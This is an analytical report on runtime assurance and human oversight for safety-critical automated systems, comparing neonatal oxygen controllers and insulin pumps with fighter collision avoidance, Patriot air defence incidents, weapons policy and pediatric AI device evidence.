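Suppose a driverless car travels at a steady 20 metres per second, and its backup system brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5)). The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks. The distance sensor may also be wrong by 3 metres. The backup has to take over when an obstacle appears to be 45 metres away (40 + 2 + 3). If it waited until 40 metres, the car might not stop in time, while a threshold of 100 metres would make the car repeatedly brake for obstacles that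 the primary system could have steered around.

With this design, engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switch works, and that the backup can handle every state in which it might take over. They do not have to prove that the primary is safe. They can write the switching rule in temporal logic and check it.

The argument fails if the monitor and the primary depend on the same faulty part. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how such shared connections make failures in complex systems hard to trace. If a loose oximeter sends a false reading to both a baby's oxygen controller and the controller's monitor, both will respond to it.

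### Fighter aircraft and insulin pumps

Both sectors already use versions of this design. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, because pilots sometimes fly into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn or while concentrating on a target. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any time.

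The developers ranked the system's three main requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could send the aircraft into another one flying in formation, and pilots would switch the system off if they found it a nuisance on low-level flights. The system therefore waits to act until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have reacted. The ranking also means that the system should withdraw and tell the pilot when its own data are doubtful, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without it.

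The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one recorded case, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and the aircraft dived faster than sound before the system recovered it. The aircraft would clearly have crashed otherwise, so no controlled trial is needed to show that the system saved the pilot.

Low blood sugar can cause seizures in children with type 1 diabetes, often while the family is asleep. An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose on a programmed schedule. With predictive suspension, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software forecasts the level about half an hour ahead, and the pump stops delivering insulin if the forecast is too low.

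In a study published in 2015, Bruce Buckingham and colleagues tested this at home on 81 children, switching the function on or off at random each night for 42 nights. The typical child aged 11 to 14 spent 4.6% of the night below 70 milligrams per decilitre with suspension and 10.1% without it. For those aged 4 to 10, the figures were 3.1% and 6.2%. Average glucose rose slightly, but morning ketones, a sign of too little insulin, did not increase. In 2018, Mary Abraham and colleagues published a six-month Australian trial of 154 people aged 8 to 20. Time at low glucose fell from 2.8% to 1.5% with suspension, and from 3.0% to 2.6% with a pump and sensor alone.

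These good results are for a measurement, as the oxygen controller's were for time in range. Severe low blood sugar is rare, so trials of this size can't show convincingly whether fewer children had seizures.

| Part | Ground collision avoidance | Insulin suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The pilot | The insulin schedule chosen by the family and clinic |
| Monitor | Predicted recovery path, compared with a terrain map | Glucose sensor and forecast |
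| Backup | Roll upright and pull up | Stop insulin for a limited time |
| When the backup takes over | At the last moment | Well before glucose is low |
| Who can override it | The pilot | The child or a parent |

The same switching rule explains both timings. A pull-up works within seconds, so the fighter's system can wait. Insulin already delivered keeps lowering glucose for hours, so the pump has to stop early.

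Engineers in both sectors should rank their requirements openly, but they need not choose the same order. A fighter pilot has good reason to fly close to the ground and to want no interruptions. A sleeping child gains nothing from being close to a dangerous glucose level, and suspending insulin unnecessarily usually raises the reading only slightly, so a pump can reasonably intervene more often.

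In both systems, the primary controller is a person or a schedule that people wrote. The systems' records are good evidence that a simple backup can correct human errors, but weaker evidence that it could correct the errors of a learned controller, which may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

### Systems that have no harmless off switch

A safe state is the condition a system moves to when it fails or is unsure. A train can usually stop, but many systems have no state that is safe for long.

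An insulin pump can't stay off for long. It delivers fast-acting insulin, which leaves no lasting reserve in the body, so a child who gets none for several hours may develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Pumps that suspend delivery automatically therefore limit each suspension to about two hours, then resume the background dose even if nobody has responded.

The oxygen controller has no obvious safe default either. Dropping to ordinary air could starve the baby of oxygen, and switching to pure oxygen could damage the eyes. Holding the last setting can also be harmful. If the sensor falls off just after the controller has raised the oxygen to 60% during a pause in breathing, the baby will still be receiving 60% after breathing resumes. A better choice is to return to a level that the nurse has set for this baby, sound an alarm and wait for someone to take over. IEC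 60601-1-10, the international standard for devices that automatically control a patient's physiology, calls this a fallback mode. It is safe only while the baby's needs stay roughly the same, so the assurance case has to include how quickly a nurse will arrive.

The usual safe state for a weapon is to hold fire. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

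Some drones can continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed, according to Just Security. Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could also carry on without a radio signal, adjusting their flight paths and picking out targets within groups that operators had selected. An army that expects jamming has a reason to build weapons this way, because otherwise the enemy could stop every attack by blocking the radio. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the target.

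Holding fire is also a poor safe state when a missile is heading for a full barracks. Between firing and holding fire, the air-defence system could ask the operator to approve each shot, pass the object to a battery with a better view, or engage only objects whose speed and path no airliner could match. It could also sound the alarm so that people on the base take shelter. If the shelters work, the system can hold fire in more doubtful cases, just as a baby's controller can rely on a simpler fallback if a nurse is near.

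An enemy can exploit whichever safe state the designers choose. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that civilian industries already have much of the engineering that armed forces need, and that the question is what to add or harden for use against an adversary. Runtime assurance is one technique that needs hardening, because an enemy might make a missile resemble an airliner so that the monitor orders the system to hold fire.

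### The cost of each error

Each example system can act when it should not or hold back when it should act.

| System | Acts when it should not | Holds back when it should act |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen controller | Raises the oxygen because of a false low reading; repeated exposure may harm the eyes | Treats a real drop as a loose sensor; the baby goes short of oxygen until a nurse responds |
| Air-defence system | Fires at an airliner or friendly aircraft; everyone on board may die | Treats a real missile as an airliner; people on the base may die |

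Suppose an object on the radar is either a missile that would kill 10 people or an airliner with 150 on board. Let *p* be the probability that it is a missile, and assume that any shot hits. The expected number of deaths is 10*p* if the system holds fire and 150(1 − *p*) if it fires. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only when *p* is greater than 150 ÷ 160, or about 94%.

The threshold is useful as a minimum. If the system can't reach 94% confidence in this situation, even someone who cared only about the number of deaths would not want it to fire. Passing the threshold would not make the shot lawful, because the attacker must still do everything feasible to check the target, and the calculation doesn't show whether another minute of checking was possible.

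The same method gives a very different answer for the baby. Suppose, with invented weights, that a minute of unneeded oxygen does one unit of harm and a minute of untreated low oxygen does five. The controller should then respond to a low reading if there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is genuine. It can also reverse a mistaken adjustment a minute later, whereas an interceptor's strike on an airliner is irreversible. Small errors still matter if they happen many times a day, so the developer has to assess the total exposure as well as each adjustment.

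### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot can engage aircraft and missiles largely automatically, much like this report's example system.

On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was descending. The classification criteria were broad and not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder but received no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power without any warning to the pilots.

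The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew fired in what it believed was self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

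On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, the Army had by then told units to keep their launchers on standby. When a supposed missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired without an order to shoot.

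A person therefore decided to fire in the first case, but apparently not in the second. Writers on autonomous weapons call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and often treat the first as safer. The crew that fired on the Tornado was in the loop, but its only information about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot had done well against its intended targets, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. Hypothetically, if the software had recognised all nine missiles and wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. Only about 69% of its missile warnings would then have been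 right, far below the 94% in the earlier example. In reality, many batteries saw each aircraft, so there were far more chances for error.

The Defense Science Board found that the transponder system had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries had too little information about the air battle around them. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. The Army later revised the software and put more effort into training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootings, warned in 2017 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

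UNIDIR makes a similar point about human supervision in general. Aerospace research found that automation can add to operators' mental workload while leaving them less aware of what the machine is doing, so they may have to intervene when they understand it least. A nurse has the same problem when called to a baby whose controller has been compensating for a worsening lung infection for hours, although the nurse can look at the baby, while the Patriot crew could not see the Tornado.

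### "Appropriate" human judgement in American policy

The Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, explains that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop to approve every attack, contrary to common belief.

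The Pentagon has never formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's function, how it might fail, the time available and the surroundings. That is a reasonable argument against a single rule for every weapon, but each programme still has to write down the level it has chosen, in terms that engineers can test, and defend the choice.

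Some other parts of the directive are easier to check, because an evaluator could test them with real crews. The controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The system in the Tornado case could have met most of these requirements and still not given the crew the information it needed.

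According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House has ordered an update to the directive and a review every year, but no replacement has been made public yet. Any assurance case that cites the directive will therefore need regular checking.

Congress may make part of the policy harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining the phrase more precisely.

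### British policy and the idea of command

A 2022 British government policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. An air-defence system in automatic mode could satisfy the policy either way, provided that the limits suit the situation. But an operator with two seconds to react adds little to limits that a commander set the day before, and a developer could overlook how much depends on those limits.

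The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has adopted similar language, moving from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who describe this change in *Meaningful Human Command*, would go further and replace control with command. Under mission command, which many Western armies practise, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress, but lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the older idea of control assumes that a person manages every detail, which becomes impractical as machines do more.

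This describes automatic air defence quite well, since the commander makes the main decisions before the attack. But mission command relies on trust in a subordinate who understands the purpose of an order and notices when following it would defeat that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant ordered to shoot down missiles knows without being told that the commander does not want an airliner shot down, but a machine needs that limit in its requirements.

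### The clinician, the parents and the child

At the bedside, a clinician supervises the machine, and other people have a say in whether to use it. Parents normally consent for a young child after learning about the benefits, risks and alternatives, and they can change their minds. Doctors can treat a child in an emergency without waiting for consent, and they can ask a court to settle a serious dispute.

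Assent is the child's own agreement. In 2016, the American Academy of Pediatrics described seeking it as helping the child understand the condition, explaining what will happen, checking the child's understanding, and asking whether the child is willing. It advises doctors not to ask for a child's view unless they intend to take it seriously. In England, the House of Lords' 1985 Gillick decision allows a child under 16 who understands a treatment well enough to consent to it without a parent.

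Unlike a premature baby, a nine-year-old with an insulin pump can give assent. The child might agree to the pump but hate the sensor's alarms at school, and taking the sensor off would defeat the whole safety design. Asking for assent is therefore good engineering as well as good ethics, because the monitor works only while the child is willing to wear it. Asking can also reveal requirements that adults might not have suggested, such as a quieter alarm.

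Air defence has no equivalent of consent. A commander authorises the system on behalf of the armed force, and the people in a passing airliner do not know the system exists. The people on the base may not have a choice either. If an assurance methodology has a box for "authorisation", a commander's order and a parent's signature could both satisfy it, although only the parent acts on behalf of the person at risk.

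Taking over also means different things in the two settings. A nurse can do the controller's job by hand, although the patient then spends somewhat less time in the target range. An air-defence operator can't intercept twenty missiles manually, so often the only option is to stop the system, which may itself be dangerous.

### Writing oversight into the plan

Good principles for human control help only if a development programme has to act on them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Pentagon's process for acquiring software. They imagined a targeting system that combines images, radar and intelligence reports and recommends targets to a person, who makes the final decision. They then worked through the planning stage for this system and for ordinary flight-planning software, to see whether staff could learn from official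 guidance what to write and what to check.

They rated the guidance for the targeting system as explicit on testing, but only partial on data, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight. The Pentagon has published plenty of general advice on responsible AI, but the software process does not require staff to document how people will supervise the system, and no review before development begins checks whether they can override it. The flight-planning program needs less, because a planner can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. The user of the targeting system has to recognise when a recommendation rests on conditions that are new to the model.

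The study is evidence of a gap in the paperwork, but it does not show that any real weapon lacks proper controls. One person did all the rating, the scenario was invented, and Lugo and Davis looked only at planning. Their list of principal documents also leaves out Directive 3000.09, whose requirements for displays and controls would fill some of the gap if the targeting system counted as part of a weapon.

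Lugo and Davis want oversight to be a mandatory part of the planning documents for AI systems. A methodology for both sectors could require a short oversight plan, filled in separately for each mode of operation. Below are possible plans for the two example systems, with invented times.

| Entry in the plan | Oxygen controller | Air-defence system, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the system unsure | Missing or implausible oxygen readings | Conflicting evidence about what an object is |
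| What it does then | Returns to the nurse's chosen oxygen level and sounds an alarm | Holds fire, alerts the operator and warns the base |
| Who can take over, and in what time | A nurse, within one minute | The operator, within ten seconds |
| What that person can see independently | The baby's colour and breathing | Civil flight data and reports from other radars |
| What that person can do | Adjust the oxygen by hand | Stop the system, or approve a single shot |
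| What happens if nobody responds | The alarm goes to a second nurse | The system keeps holding fire, and people stay in the shelters |
| Who agreed to its use | The parents, after an explanation | The commander, within legal limits |

The entry on independent information deserves the closest review because, if it is blank, the person taking over can only repeat the machine's mistake, as the Tornado inquiry found.

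## Gathering evidence that fits the patients or the battlefield

"A nurse takes over within one minute" is a claim about one ward with its current staff. Another hospital that copied this claim into its plan would have to time its own nurses. Figures about software also depend on the setting. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a tool that detects disease on chest X-rays. Among patients with fluid around the lungs, the tool detected it in 76.3% of inpatients but only 46.8% of outpatients at the maker's default threshold. Inpatients are usually sicker, so their fluid may have been easier to see.

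On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that a small rounding error in Patriot's timekeeping grew for as long as the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the error had shifted the radar's search area by nearly 700 metres. Patriot's designers had expected crews in Europe to move it often and run it for a few hours at a time, too briefly for the error to matter much. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place and ran for days, so the old test results, though still true, came from a different operating context.

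### Two useful calculations

An average can hide a group of patients for whom a system works badly. Suppose engineers test a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 (2%) are children. The model is right about 12 of the children (60%) and 938 of the 980 adults (95.7%), so it is right about 950 patients altogether:

(0.02 × 60%) + (0.98 × 95.7%) ≈ 95%

A hospital that saw only the 95% would have no reason to worry. Even if the model were wrong about every child, its overall accuracy would be 93.8%.

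Reporting the children's results separately reveals the problem, but 20 children are too few to measure it well. The model gave 12 correct answers out of 20, so its true accuracy in children could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

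An air-defence system that intercepts all 20 targets in a test could still have a failure rate of up to about 15%. To show that it misclassifies fewer than one airliner in 10,000, engineers would need it to classify about 30,000 airliner tracks without a mistake.

The large trial of oxygen controllers put 539 babies on automatic control and found no evidence that it injured any of them. If it injured none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the injury rate of about one in 180. At that rate, automatic control could injure about 140 of the 25,000 babies born this early in Europe each year.

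The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Twenty shots at the same type of drone on one clear afternoon are closer to a single trial than to twenty, and a thousand oxygen readings from one baby are weak evidence about another baby.

### How few children are in the data

Children make up an even smaller share of public medical image collections than the 2% in the example. A study published in *Nature Health* in April 2026 examined 203 of these datasets. According to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 135 had usable age data, and children made up 1.2% of the patients in those datasets (6,026 of 512,608). Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in American practice. The datasets held 128 adult X-rays for each child's X-ray and 317 adult CT scans for each child's. Cincinnati Children's,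 the research team's hospital, reports in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) that the gap was smallest for ultrasound, at about six to one.

The study does not show what every product was trained on, because companies may have private data on children. But researchers rely heavily on public data, and they often can't tell how old the patients were. An earlier version of the study, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), found eight datasets that left out patients' ages even though their images came from sources that gave them.

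The team also tested how well models trained on mostly adult data work on children. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, using four collections of chest X-rays from Vietnam, Spain and the United States, and set each model's alarm threshold on the same kind of data. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged up to 10 from a Vietnamese hospital, so every alarm was false. The false-alarm rate was higher for younger children, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and rate.

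A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors use a higher cut-off for calling it enlarged. The models couldn't learn this from adult images. Correcting for differences in image contrast did not solve the problem, and the pattern appeared whichever collection the team used for training, so a difference between hospitals is an unlikely explanation. However, these were experimental models, and a test on healthy children can't show how often a model would miss a heart that is enlarged.

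Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) gives another example, an algorithm developed in adults to assess thyroid lumps. In children its specificity was 36%, so it raised a false alarm for nearly two-thirds of those without the disease.

Labels seldom help doctors avoid such tools. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 42 (4.4%) had labels that specified ages under 18, and five were exclusively for children. Another 565 labels did not mention age.

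For devices, the FDA counts patients as pediatric until they turn 22, so a manufacturer's "pediatric" evidence could come entirely from 20-year-olds. Of the 116 devices with labels that included anyone under 22, 74 were for people aged 18 and over.

In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), Brewster, Nagy and colleagues examined validation data, which manufacturers use to test a finished model, rather than training data. They counted 149 of 876 devices (17%) as authorised for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues' figure of 4.4% is probably lower because they counted labels such as "all ages" separately. The approval documents reported validation data that included children for 28 of the 149 devices and only adults for 22. They were unclear about the other 99. Some of those devices may have been tested on children, but a hospital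 can't put unpublished results in its assurance case.

### When adult tools work in children

Some tools developed on adults also work in children. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, trained a model on bowel samples from 8,421 adults to recognise coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers damage to the gut. They tested it on 708 children at two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The area under the curve was 98.8% in children and 99.1% in adults.

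Despite those nearly identical scores, the model missed 17 of the 86 children with coeliac disease (20%) at the standard threshold, compared with about 11% of the adults with the disease. When Jaeckle and colleagues let the model give no answer for the 104 children with an intermediate probability, it found every case among the other 604, although the margin of error allows for a miss rate of up to about 6%. Only 77 of the 708 children were under six, so the evidence is much stronger for teenagers than for toddlers.

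Before relying on adult evidence, a developer should ask whether the feature the model uses changes with age. The size of the heart relative to the chest changes as a child grows, whereas coeliac damage may look similar under a microscope at any age.

Studies of chest X-ray tools suggest the same. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested an adult tool on 2,273 children's X-rays and measured an accuracy of 87.5%. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when they excluded heart size and children up to the age of two. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, also had good results with an adult tool, measuring an area under the curve of 0.94 on 958 X-rays. But the children were aged 2 to 14, and one author is from Lunit, the company that makes the tool.

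Changing the alarm threshold can also help. The software in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024) scores each possible finding and normally raises an alarm at 15%. For children, the best thresholds were 11% for a collapsed lung, 6% for fluid around the lungs, and still 15% for nodules. In children under two, a threshold of 3% detected more cases of collapsed lung.

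However, adjusting a model's threshold can't make up for gaps in its training. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that adult-trained models generally did worse in children. In children up to age two, adjusting thresholds raised the share of collapsed lungs detected only from 50% to 60%. *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025) describes a smaller review of 15 studies, in which only two models did about equally well in children and adults. Both had the fairly simple task of outlining organs on CT scans.

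These results don't justify banning adult tools from children's hospitals, but "works in children" is too broad a claim for an assurance case. A hospital can test a narrower claim, such as "detects fluid around the lungs in children aged 2 to 14, at this threshold", which also makes clear that babies are outside the operating context.

### Whether babies are healthier

An accurate tool does not necessarily make patients healthier, and few manufacturers can show that theirs does. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

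By that standard, the evidence on oxygen controllers is unusually good. In the large trial, known as FiO2-C, researchers randomly assigned babies born at 23 to 27 weeks to automatic control or to ordinary adjustment by hand, balancing the groups within each hospital by sex and age at birth. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* gives these results:

| Outcome | Automatic control | Manual control |
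|---|---|---|
| Death | 48 of 536 (9%) | 50 of 541 (9%) |
| Serious bowel disease | 27 of 538 (5%) | 36 of 542 (7%) |
| Chronic lung disease | 104 of 486 (21%) | 110 of 485 (23%) |
| Severe eye disease | 86 of 491 (18%) | 95 of 496 (19%) |
| Any of these (main outcome) | 206 of 534 (39%) | 222 of 538 (41%) |

Every row slightly favors the controller, but the uncertainty is large. If 41% of babies have a bad outcome under manual control, the rate under automatic control could be anywhere from about 31% to 47% within the trial's margin of error.

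It is uncertain why more time in the target range did not clearly improve the babies' health. Time in range may matter less than doctors believed, or the nurses in these hospitals may already have been preventing the most harmful swings. If the nurses are the explanation, the controller might do more good in a ward with too few of them. That would be a different operating context, and the trial can't settle the question.

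The trial's results also don't cover every controller. Franz and colleagues advise testing control algorithms before routine use, so a manufacturer with a new algorithm needs its own evidence, even if the algorithm targets the same saturation range.

### Opponents who adapt

Nobody designs a baby's breathing to defeat an oxygen controller. Weapons developers face opponents who look for the conditions that their tests missed.

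Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days with a group of Marines, training a system to detect people approaching on foot. On the seventh day they challenged eight of the Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking Marines, and its good results on them that week did not predict how it would perform against these tactics.

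An opponent like this undermines the rule of three. Suppose that one flight path in 10,000 makes an air-defence system mistake a missile for an airliner. Engineers who test 3,000 random paths have only about a one-in-four chance of finding it. An enemy who does find it can use it for every missile, and the system may then fail almost every time. The failure rate from random tests therefore doesn't predict how often the system will fail under deliberate attack.

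Developers therefore need a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. If the team fails, that result is hard to interpret unless the assurance case states how long the team tried, what equipment it had and how much it knew about the software. The result goes out of date because the enemy keeps learning, so an air-defence unit should name the events that would require new tests, such as the appearance of a new type of drone.

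The Ministry of Defence covers some of this in JSP 936. Teams must analyse threats to the system in its operating context, and the ministry recommends that they also cover the development environment, supply chain and data behind it. They must tell the risk owners about every remaining known weakness. They must also define and demonstrate how the AI responds to foreseeable inputs it was not designed for. In a fast-changing environment, the risk owners must understand the uncertainty and explain it to everyone involved in operating the system.

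Real attacks are also rare, so they provide little data. JSP 936 suggests giving rare classes a larger share of the training data than they have in the real world, so that the model learns to recognise them. This is sensible for training, but a test with the same mix would understate the share of missile warnings that are false, because friendly aircraft can vastly outnumber missiles in real operations, as they did in Iraq. Jaeckle and colleagues' adult data similarly contained extra coeliac cases. They corrected the model's probabilities for this and tested it on consecutive child patients at the hospitals.

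Developers can add simulated attacks, but the Ministry of Defence warns that AI may respond to features of synthetic data that people don't notice. A classifier might learn to recognise the simulator's unnaturally clean radar returns instead of the missile. The ministry also wants training data to come from sensors like those on the real system. It recommends test cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating context.

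No test range fully reproduces combat. The crew on a range knows that a target is coming, and nobody is trying to kill them. Their radios also usually work, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters. An evaluator can cut the radio link, add decoys and keep the crew awake all night, but can't make them believe they are about to die.

### The "military delta"

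Armed forces buy a lot of civil technology, and the evidence for it comes from peacetime. JSP 936 tells programmes to use civil standards where possible, to check that they apply, and to consult military standards for what it calls "military delta" requirements. When the ministry buys a civil robot or autonomous system that contains AI, the team must identify the military delta in its operating context, meaning how the conditions of military use differ from those it was designed for. The team must then test how far the AI's performance drops and identify the added risks, especially those from hostile action.

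Hospitals could use the same idea when they adapt adult technology for children. The table compares two invented products: a drone detector bought from an airport supplier for the air-defence system, and an adult version of the component that judges whether a low oxygen reading is genuine.

| Question | Airport drone detector on a military base | Adult oxygen-reading checker on a neonatal ward |
|---|---|---|
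| What was it built for? | Hobby drones near runways | Adults in intensive care |
| What is different now? | Jamming, decoys, smoke, and pilots who want to avoid detection | Tiny limbs, constant movement, and frequent pauses in breathing |
| What could go wrong? | It misses a drone flown to look like a bird | It dismisses a real drop in oxygen because sudden drops are less common in adults |
| What happens after an error? | A gun may fire at the wrong object, whereas the airport would only have closed a runway | A baby may go without oxygen |
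| Which evidence may still hold? | Tests of the camera's resolution and weatherproofing | Tests of the electronics and alarm volume |
| What new evidence is needed? | Trials with a red team on a site like the base | Recordings from preterm babies, with experts' judgements of each drop |

The difference between settings includes how people use the output. A detector's false alarm rate may be tolerable at an airport but far too high once the detector is connected to a gun, even if its performance hasn't changed.

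The buyer also needs somewhere to record the difference. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a British defence handbook that recommends "system cards", which describe the risks and environment of a whole AI system, because a card for the model alone does not give enough context. A hospital could keep the same kind of card, listing the ages and weights of the babies in the supporting studies.

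Preterm babies differ from adults in much the same ways every year, so hospitals can gradually close the gap in the evidence by collecting data. In war, an enemy may open a new gap as soon as engineers have closed the old one.

### What developers may test, and on whom

American rules on research with children depend on the risk and on whether the child might benefit. An ethics board can approve a study with minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life. It can approve a greater risk if the study might directly benefit the child and the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the alternatives. If the child has no prospect of direct benefit, the risk may be only slightly more than minimal, and the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's condition. Researchers normally also need the parents' permission and the assent of children old enough to give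 it.

A trial of oxygen controllers can meet these conditions because each baby might benefit and nurses can intervene. But no board would let engineers lower a baby's oxygen to find out whether the controller detects the drop. They have to test its response on a bench simulator or wait for a drop to happen naturally.

These protections can expose more children to untested technology by keeping them out of research. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that many manufacturers test devices on adults first because children's safety is so important, and report that pediatric devices can lag behind adult ones by as much as ten years. In the meantime, a doctor with no pediatric device may use the adult one on a child, without a study protocol or anyone collecting the results.

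Weapons developers, by contrast, can destroy their test targets. They can shoot down an old fighter converted to fly without a pilot and lose only the aircraft. American law also requires major weapons programmes to complete realistic operational tests before full-rate production. But interceptors can cost millions of dollars each, test ranges have limited space, and an opponent may be watching. Nobody may fire at a crewed aircraft to see whether the system would stop in time. When soldiers or other people take part in research on military AI, JSP 936 requires the ministry's teams to follow its separate rules on human participants.

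Both sectors can learn a lot from shadow mode, in which the software receives real data and records what it would do but controls nothing. An air-defence unit can disconnect its launchers and run the classifier on civil air traffic. At 1,000 flights a day, the unit would collect 30,000 tracks in a month. But most would come from airliners on regular routes with working transponders, so the unit would also need recordings of aircraft in unusual situations, such as an emergency descent.

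Running an oxygen controller in shadow mode can show whether it would have responded to a loose sensor, but is less useful for judging treatment. If the controller would have given more oxygen than the nurse did, the baby's next reading reflects the nurse's choice, and nobody knows how the baby would have responded to the controller's.

To learn that, a hospital has to let the controller act. It can begin with a few stable babies and a nurse beside each cot, and an independent committee can stop the trial if the results look bad. An air-defence unit can begin by requiring approval for every shot, but this provides little evidence about how the system behaves in automatic mode. The first full test of automatic mode may be a real attack, with no comparison group and no committee that can stop the test.

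## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it

Some risk will remain in either system, however well engineers test it and whatever protective measures they add. Someone has to accept this residual risk or refuse to use the machine. Hospitals and armed forces make this decision by different rules, and the people who accept the risk are not always answerable to the people who could be hurt.

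### The American risk matrix

American weapons engineers rate each hazard with the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard whose definition of a mishap excludes intended deaths. They choose a severity category and a probability level, then look up the resulting risk level. The numerical ranges below are the Department of Defense's example, and a programme can define others.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
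|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

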